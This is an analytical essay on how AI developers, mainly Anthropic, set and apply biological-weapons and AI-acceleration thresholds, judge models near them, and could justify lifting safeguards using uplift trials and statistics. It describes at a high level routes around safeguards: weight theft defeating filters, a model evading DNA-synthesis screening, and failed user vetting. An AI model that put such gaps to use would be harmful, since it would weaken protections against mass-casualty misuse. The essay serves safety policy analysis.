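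Anthropic also now listed the virus protocol trial, its main evidence on CBRN-4 for earlier models, under known weapons. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. That was below Anthropic's original cutoff of 4.5 but not the 1.8 that had replaced it, so the company didn't count the result as notable.

The model came close to leading human performance on one test related to novel weapons, which involved predicting how well RNA sequences would perform an unspecified function and then designing better ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the relevant US labour market. The model's average score beat three quarters of them on both parts and 90% on prediction, but it didn't beat the best person on either. Anthropic considers a strong result necessary but not sufficient evidence that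 a model can design novel biological sequences, a skill used in many possible ways of making a weapon.

The larger difficulty was the wording of CB-2. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the relevant attackers "significant help" in the literal sense, because they made almost any research team more productive. It said it had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text.

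It did so in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the danger better. A model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, which is much more help than the old text required. But the new text also lowers the required scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with COVID-19 or worse, so a model could meet the new definition by enabling a weapon that the old one would have excluded.

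### Mythos 5, near the border

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 two weeks after the revision took effect. It judged that the underlying model fell short of the new CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and considered the model close to the threshold.

The strongest evidence that the model had reached the threshold came from an exercise in protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using language models. Three were specialists in plant disease, including world-leading ones, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

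With six teams, luck could easily have affected the ranking. If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5). If a specialist team were twice as likely as a generalist team to take each place, generalists would still do so about 8% of the time (3/9 × 2/8). The result therefore favours no difference over a moderate specialist advantage by a factor of about 2.4, which is suggestive but far from decisive. No difference would be worrying, because CB-2 is about whether the model can replace specialists.

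Mythos 5 also did well at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. In some runs, Anthropic gave the models potentially misleading training data. Several earlier models performed worse with it, but Mythos 5 did not, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment. Several red-teamers reported that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

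Against this, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgment. It would notice a flaw in a user's plan and carry out the plan anyway. Five three-person teams used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic added that models tend to do worse in real research than in well-defined tests, and that getting the best out of them takes expertise. But the company couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, so part of its case rested on reviewers' opinions of written plans.

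Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would almost certainly have failed to show that Mythos 5 was "sufficiently far" below the threshold, because the model was near it. Anthropic would then have had to treat Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold, as it had with Claude Opus 4 on weaker evidence.

The change of wording probably mattered too. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Most readers would call that "significant help", the phrase Anthropic had removed two weeks earlier. The old text was too broad, and Anthropic had announced in April, well before this release, that it intended to change it. Still, a reader applying the February definition might well have placed Mythos 5 over the threshold if the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19.

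### Extra protection without the designation

Anthropic nevertheless gave Fable 5, the public version, its wider biology filters. Vetted scientists can apply for access to the unrestricted capabilities.

These filters provide most of what Anthropic's plan calls for at CB-2, ASL-3-strength protection over a wider range of uses. Declaring the threshold crossed would have also required Anthropic to advise policymakers, but it would have added no new safeguards for users or weights. As with the sabotage reports, Anthropic supplied much of the protection while avoiding the formal finding.

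It makes more difference for theft. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security, which is not designed to stop states that target the company. It thought a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. CB-2 is about well-resourced attackers, and a filter does nothing against an attacker who has the weights. Anthropic's industry recommendation addresses this gap, but its company plan doesn't. Anthropic argued that such attackers didn't seem to be prioritising these attempts, and rated the overall risk as low but higher than for any previous model.

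### Mythos 5.1 and its outside reviewers

In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, with "some uncertainty", and kept the wider biology filters. It repeated the rice exercise with five biologists. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

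Experts who tried to develop weapons scenarios were less impressed. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. As further evidence against CB-2, Anthropic noted that the model sometimes misstated the findings of real papers and that it wrote laboratory plans without accounting for limits on space or staff.

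Those weaknesses may partly reflect the version Anthropic tested. The red-teamers used an earlier snapshot without safety training, and Anthropic suspected that its flaws were somewhat more pronounced than the released model's. Anthropic saw similar flaws in the released model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence. The 2025 policy counted this kind of elicitation problem against the developer. Better prompting and tools also reduced some of the flaws, but the model still lacked new ideas.

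The outside reviewers who had counted fewer than ten experts behind the decision agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2. They objected that the decision depended so much on those few people's opinions, and doubted that such slow methods could keep up with faster progress. They also suspected that Anthropic had under-tested the model on the RNA task. The human participants had two or three hours, at a market rate of roughly $150–250 an hour, while the model had a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which would cost a customer $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

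Anthropic's results partly support this complaint. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic doubled its token allowance, extended its time limit from two hours to 24 and gave it eight earlier attempts to learn from. The earlier attempts may explain much of that gain. A higher RNA score would probably not have changed the decision, because Anthropic based it on the model's weak ideas and poor judgment, which this task hardly tests.

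The reviewers' most practical objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the biological evidence before release, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research. They suggested letting an outside assessor see the unpublished data and ask questions, as SecureBio had done for a recent risk report. This would give the public a second opinion on evidence that only Anthropic can see, though it would not produce better evidence about the model.

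### Observing or expecting faster AI progress

Anthropic was uncertain whether the CB-2 threshold had been crossed and did not declare it crossed. But in November 2026, it declared its AI research threshold met before observing what the threshold describes.

Anthropic had trouble defining this threshold from the start. The February version described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The difference is large because doubling research effort usually produces much less than double the progress.

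In the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says the threshold can be met in two ways. Models could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is whichever is faster: the pace it would have expected, or the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
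- It must be plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in the effective scale of AI training, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down, so that overall progress is steady.

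Until the autumn, Anthropic's answer was always no. In April it found that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, but attributed the gain to causes other than AI doing research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Its August risk report mentioned early signs of a possible acceleration. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the threshold was not met because it did "not observe" a sustained doubling caused by AI and because the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Both reasons were about the present, although the policy had also covered expectations since July.

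Outsiders could not check the first reason properly because Anthropic had redacted many of its internal measures of acceleration. METR, which had access to internal data, published its own assessment on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

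Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR's estimate nearly matches the policy's description of an observed doubling, including its cause. The match is incomplete because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, on which models often improve faster than on open-ended work. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's figure and still say it had not observed a doubling in overall capabilities. Anthropic relied on its forecast instead, so it did not have to settle that question.

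### Designation by forecast and by failed exclusion

Both kinds of designation let a developer act before it has proof, but they require different beliefs. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 5% chance that progress has already doubled and a 60% chance that it will double within a year. A rule based on failed exclusion would apply, because 5% is too high to dismiss, but a rule based on observation would not. The policy doesn't define "expect", but if it means "think more likely than not", a rule based on expectation would apply because of the 60% forecast. If the forecast were 30%, the expectation rule would not apply, but the failed-exclusion rule still would.

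A forecast can trigger a designation earlier than observation would, but it requires more confidence than a finding of "cannot rule out". Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards because Anthropic lacked confidence that they were unnecessary. In November 2026, Anthropic needed enough confidence to make a prediction. The 2025 policy had combined forecasting with the "cannot rule out" rule. Staff had to forecast how much a model's scores would rise, and Anthropic had to act if it couldn't show that the model would stay below the threshold.

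Forecasts also have an advantage for outsiders, because a prediction of doubled progress can turn out to be wrong, while a statement that a company can't rule something out is compatible with almost any later event. But to check the prediction, outsiders would need to know which measure and baseline Anthropic is using and when it expects the doubling, and the company keeps much of that information private.

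The November designation also differs because the acceleration threshold describes the pace of progress across the company or the whole field, while CBRN-3 and CB-2 describe what a model can do. Anthropic can test the next model against CBRN-3 or CB-2 and reach a different answer, but a weak model released next month would not show that the acceleration forecast was wrong.

Anthropic can still release and train models after the threshold is met. Meeting it triggers several planned measures: ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, which other AI systems search for problems, regular alignment assessments, and an internal team that finds jailbreaks better than the public bounty programmes do. Anthropic must also get outside review of heavily redacted risk reports on models past the threshold, although a forecast about future models leaves it somewhat unclear which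 current models this includes. The conditional promises about competitors also apply to models at this level.

In his criticism of version 3.0, Mowshowitz argued that these measures mostly guard against misuse and existing bad behaviour, and do little about the central danger of AI improving itself very quickly. He also wanted a threshold somewhere between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and runaway progress, with its own response. Anthropic wrote in the policy that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, but the July version still contained none. An intermediate threshold, such as progress 25% faster than normal, would have given Anthropic a defined response to the early signs in the August report, instead of a choice between "not met" and the highest level in its policy.

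## What evidence could lift a designation

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it would keep evaluating the model's weapons-related capabilities and that "we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. No other developer appears to have said this so explicitly, but the statement commits Anthropic to very little. "May" leaves the company free to keep the protections whatever it finds, and the announcement gives no test, date or standard of proof. The condition is also looser than the policy then in force, which required Anthropic to show that a model was *sufficiently far* below the threshold, rather than just below it.

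No developer appears to have lifted a designation from a released model since then. Anthropic cleared Claude Haiku 4.5 before release, so it doesn't count, and Google's favourable finding on Gemini 3 Pro was about a new model, not Deep Think.

The frameworks don't appear to contain a separate procedure for lifting a designation either. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could have repeated the full assessment and tried to show what the policy required. Under the 2026 policy, it would have to decide that the model is below CB-1, since its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections covers only models at CB-1. OpenAI's advisers can determine that a model is below High, and Google can reassess a model. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards after a rival's release come closest to written criteria, but they concern the rival's model and the overall risk, not new evidence about OpenAI's own model.

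### Narrower filters and vetted users

Developers have loosened safeguards without lifting a designation. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. In August the company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school-level biology now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

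Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, accurately called the change "a rewrite, not a removal". Anthropic had not lowered its estimate of the model's danger, and wrote in the same announcement that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". It could block fewer requests because it had learned to distinguish harmless ones from dangerous ones more precisely. If the 85% figure is right, Anthropic was later willing to answer most of the biology requests that Fable 5 turned away at launch.

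Exemptions change who can get a model's answers. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, life scientists can get access through a verification programme that was developed with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by launch. Vetting lowers the chance that a user intends harm, but it isn't evidence of whether the model could help someone who does. Vetting can also fail. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development.

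To lift a designation, a developer would need evidence that the model, even without filters, gives too little help to matter.

### The randomized laboratory trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence of that kind, from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial bears directly on Anthropic's promise because the models used included Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers switched off.

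The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One had the internet with all AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which they could switch between. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Staff gave them goals but no protocols, and assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

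The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

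There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

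The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 tripled what novices could do in the laboratory, but it can't exclude a doubling. Because far fewer people succeeded than the planners had expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. The result also applies to the three companies' models as a group, so it doesn't clear Opus 4 individually.

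Suppose a model counts as over the threshold if it would raise success to about 17%, and testers start out 30% confident that Opus 4 is such a model. A trial like this one would miss the effect 27% of the time. If there were no effect, it would correctly find none about 95% of the time. Finding no effect therefore lowers the testers' confidence from 30% to about 11%. Several experts did lower their estimates of the risk after seeing the result, but 11% is still far above the 1.25% at which safeguards stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

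The only other randomized laboratory trial with published results appears to be a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The o1 group's result is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

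The pilot can't rule out anything useful, and staff helped participants who got stuck. The control group's published results are also inconsistent. One success on the first attempt and one more on the second make two of five, but the reported total after both attempts is three.

AI helps novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 people with a science background did programming tasks. Participants who used AI were about four times as accurate as those who did not (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). A developer could cite this study to keep a designation or Active Site's to lift it. Active Site's laboratory result deserves more weight for a threshold about making weapons, provided it still holds for the model in question.

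### Does the null result carry over to newer models?

There is good reason to doubt that it does. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. They looked at a step in the DNA assembly task that participants could solve entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces from a list.

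Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as choosing correctly. Since only 12 of them completed the task, poor hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many had ordered a mix of right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) from the original coding.

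If all 60 had started correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. It still shows how much of the disappointing result could come from bad advice, which better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions.

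The result also depends on elicitation. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might be the easiest way to get help. An attacker with months to practise, or with software built for laboratory work, could get more from the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

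### How large a trial would have to be

Failing to find a difference is much easier than excluding one, and only the second can support lifting a designation. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without help, and a developer wants to exclude a rise to 10%. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly excluding the rise, and wants an 80% chance of succeeding if the model really makes no difference. The number of people needed in each group is

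(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.05² ≈ 235.

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The product 0.05 × 0.95 measures how much success varies between people, and the final 0.05 is the five-percentage-point rise to exclude. The trial would need 470 people in total, three times as many as Active Site recruited. With 77 people in each group and the same risk and chance, the smallest rise a trial could exclude would be from 5% to about 14%.

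| Rise to exclude, from 5% | Real effect of the model | Risk of wrongly excluding it | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 10% | None | 5% | 235 |
| To 10% | None | 1% | 381 |
| To 10% | A rise to 7% | 5% | 774 |
| To 7% | None | 5% | 1,468 |

The third row is the most discouraging because models probably help a little. An increase in success from 5% to 7% is well inside the limit, but a developer needs more than three times as many people to prove it.

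Even a trial with 235 people per group that excludes a doubling of novices' success might not be enough. If the initial probability that the model doubles their success is 30%, this result lowers it to 0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8), or 2.6%, which is still twice the earlier break-even figure. If the risk of wrongly excluding a doubling is cut from 5% to 1%, the probability falls to about 0.5%, which would justify dropping the safeguards. With these numbers a single trial could be enough, but it would need about 760 people in total and flawless elicitation, and the threshold would have to be a doubling of novices' success at these tasks.

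Small expert exercises are far weaker evidence for lifting a designation. If ten attempts produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). This roughly describes the exercise in which ten biologists wrote plans with Claude Mythos Preview and graders judged none both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. For the five teams that developed scenarios with Mythos 5, the corresponding upper limit is 45%. Lowering the limit below 5% takes 59 attempts without a success, and lowering it below 1% takes 299.

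A developer might try to avoid trials by citing a clean record in use. Anthropic accidentally produced such a record when it left its biological classifiers off for contractors. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers over eleven months. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

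If we treat this as zero cases among 50,000 people, the true rate could still be about one in 17,000, or about 6,000 such people on a service with 100 million users. The contractors hired to rate answers also aren't a random sample of the public, and most of their conversations were short. The record is mildly reassuring about how often people attempt misuse, but it contains almost no information about what would happen if a determined person tried.

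### Grounds that don't depend on a new trial

Anthropic could use a better threat model to argue that the help an AI model gives doesn't address whatever actually stops attackers. The obstacle usually proposed is a lack of laboratory skill, and the Active Site result seems to support this. But *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The trial also gives some support to this view, since more than half the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the planners had expected.

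The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps separately. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of four independent steps, it would nearly quadruple the chance of completing all four (1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8). To lift a designation on this ground, a developer would have to identify an obstacle that blocks every plausible route and show that the model doesn't lower it, because one route without that obstacle is enough to keep the designation.

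Experts are also a concern. After assessing a recent OpenAI model, SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". No randomized laboratory trial appears to have tested experts with and without AI. A null result for novices would therefore be relevant to CB-1 but not to CB-2.

Better defences against biological attacks would reduce the loss from a dangerous model even if the model stayed the same. One such defence is screening by the companies that make DNA to order. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States to make such screening mandatory.

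The defences would have to improve a great deal to justify lifting a designation. In the earlier example, the safeguards cost 10 and prevent 80% of the loss. If there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, they are justified until the loss falls from 1,000 to about 42, so a developer would need evidence that the new defences prevent about 96% of the harm. If the chance is 5%, a 75% reduction would be enough. A bill falls far short of showing either reduction, and Claude Sonnet 5 could already evade some screening methods for some pathogens.

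Whether better defences could lift a designation also depends on how the threshold is worded. Google defines its level by added expected harm, so better defences could move a model below it. Anthropic and OpenAI define theirs by the help a person gets, which better defences reduce only if they make that help useless.

**Information that is available anyway.** If novices could do as well with a search engine, the model would add nothing and the designation should be lifted. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures reflect this reasoning by targeting help beyond what is possible "without large language models". To make the case, a developer needs a trial in which an internet-only control group does about as well as the AI group. In Anthropic's own trial of written plans, the group using Opus 4 scored far higher than the internet group. Showing that each individual fact is public isn't enough, because much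 of the help lies in choosing among facts and finding out what went wrong.

The other version of the argument is that someone else's unprotected model would give the same help. Under Anthropic's wording, that doesn't count, because the other model is also a language model. Its availability reduces the benefit of the safeguards but doesn't change what the developer's own model can do. A developer that relies on this argument is accepting a danger because it can't be contained, and should say so instead of calling the model safe.

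Redefining the threshold is the easiest ground for lifting a designation because it needs no evidence about the model. The obvious precedent is Anthropic's 2026 revision of CB-2, though it kept Mythos 5 from receiving a designation rather than removing one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new text covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, and not other ways it could help.

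Revising the definition can still be right, since the old wording of CB-2 covered almost any useful model. But the developer should be able to show that the new definition follows the danger more closely, and that it would have made the change even if no model had been near the threshold. It could apply both definitions to every current model and publish the results, so that readers could see which designations changed because of evidence and which because of wording.

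### Why designations stay in place

By the time a trial can show that a model is harmless, most of the model's users have moved to a successor that the trial didn't cover. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and when Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the company was already selling Opus 4.6. METR (2026) counted four new frontier models released during the trial.

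A good result from testing the newest model could also clear several older ones, because a model that is clearly weaker than a cleared one needs no trial of its own. It can't clear the developer's next model, though, which is the one the developer will depend on for revenue.

A low result also becomes less informative as people get better at using the model. A developer that lifts the designation in March may find by September that new software has made the model much more useful. Keeping the designation avoids the risk of having to restore safeguards after users have got used to working without them.

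The developer gains little by lifting a designation. It has already built the classifiers, and a narrow weapons filter inconveniences few customers. If it lifts the designation and someone misuses the model, the decision will look reckless even if the evidence was good. Nobody can point to a particular harm from keeping an unnecessary designation, because incident reports don't include researchers who abandon a line of questioning.

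Benchmarks could in principle provide quicker evidence, but most can no longer rule anything out. Ellison, Lee and colleagues found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026) that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Some difficult tasks still distinguish between models, but recent models have improved most on those tasks, which experts think are relevant to real danger. These gains are a reason to keep designations on the newest models, though the same tasks might help clear an old or small one.

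### What it costs to keep them

The restrictions hurt biologists most. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and Constantin reports that some users had sessions stop in the middle of harmless work. The lost benefit could be large, since nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs worked in a test of designing proteins that bind to medical targets, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Scientists outside the access programme can't use that ability, and the first organisations admitted were all American.

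However, lifting the CB-1 designation wouldn't solve this, because the wider filters are the ones that block professional biology. Anthropic applied those wider filters to Fable 5 while maintaining that the model had not reached CB-2, so there is no formal designation to lift. A rule about designations would therefore miss the most burdensome safeguards. Each set of filters should have criteria for removal, whatever finding led to it.

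METR argues that deploying safeguards early also lets developers use attacks and customer complaints to make them more accurate. Fable 5 partly supports this, since Anthropic removed most of the unnecessary blocks within about two months. On this view, better filters will reduce the burden on legitimate users sooner than trials can justify removing the filters. That may well be true for everyday questions, but it is less likely for virology, where legitimate and dangerous requests can be identical.

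### Review dates and criteria fixed in advance

Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A precautionary designation accepts the first risk to avoid the second. Setting a review date would limit the first risk. When Anthropic wrote that it might remove the protections on Claude Opus 4, it could have added when it would reassess them and what evidence it would look for.

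If a developer fixed its criteria in advance, researchers would also know how large a trial to run before spending money on it. Outsiders could check whether the developer kept its word, which they can't do when the wording is "may remove or adjust". The developer would also find it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result, whether it supported lifting the designation or keeping it.

Forecasts can help set the criteria. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in the Active Site trial, so the result surprised them. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also judged that a future trial finding a fivefold uplift would be associated with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such estimates are speculative,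 but they connect a trial result to a level of danger before anyone knows the result.

There are also serious objections to setting lifting criteria in advance. Anthropic gave up tests specified in advance in 2024 because they went out of date, and lifting criteria could become outdated too. A developer that writes its own criteria can also make them easy to meet. Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of where AI helps. A developer would learn more from these observations about which requests to filter, but couldn't use them to determine when to stop filtering.

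A workable compromise would fix the standard and leave the choice of tasks open. The developer could state the largest increase in novices' success it is willing to accept, the risk of error, the control group and the effort it will put into elicitation. It could then choose the tasks shortly before each trial and have outside reviewers confirm that they are hard enough. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, alongside the quick tests that developers run before release. Several developers could share the cost of a trial. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 235 people per group would cost about $5.8 million. It would probably cost less, since METR says most of the costs are fixed.

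METR's proposal assumes that a developer can reverse its decision if a later trial finds a problem. That is true of filters, which Anthropic could switch back on within days, but not of security, because nobody can recover stolen weights. Relaxing protection of the weights should therefore require much stronger evidence than narrowing a filter, and the two should have separate criteria.

Safeguards should not lapse automatically on the review date, because a developer could then remove them by waiting and testing nothing. That would reverse the burden of proof that led to the designation. It would be enough to require the developer to publish, by that date, any new evidence and its reasons for keeping, narrowing or removing each safeguard. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months, and in its August 2026 report it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed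 in February from "very low" to "low". It could use the same reports to reconsider whether older precautions are still necessary.
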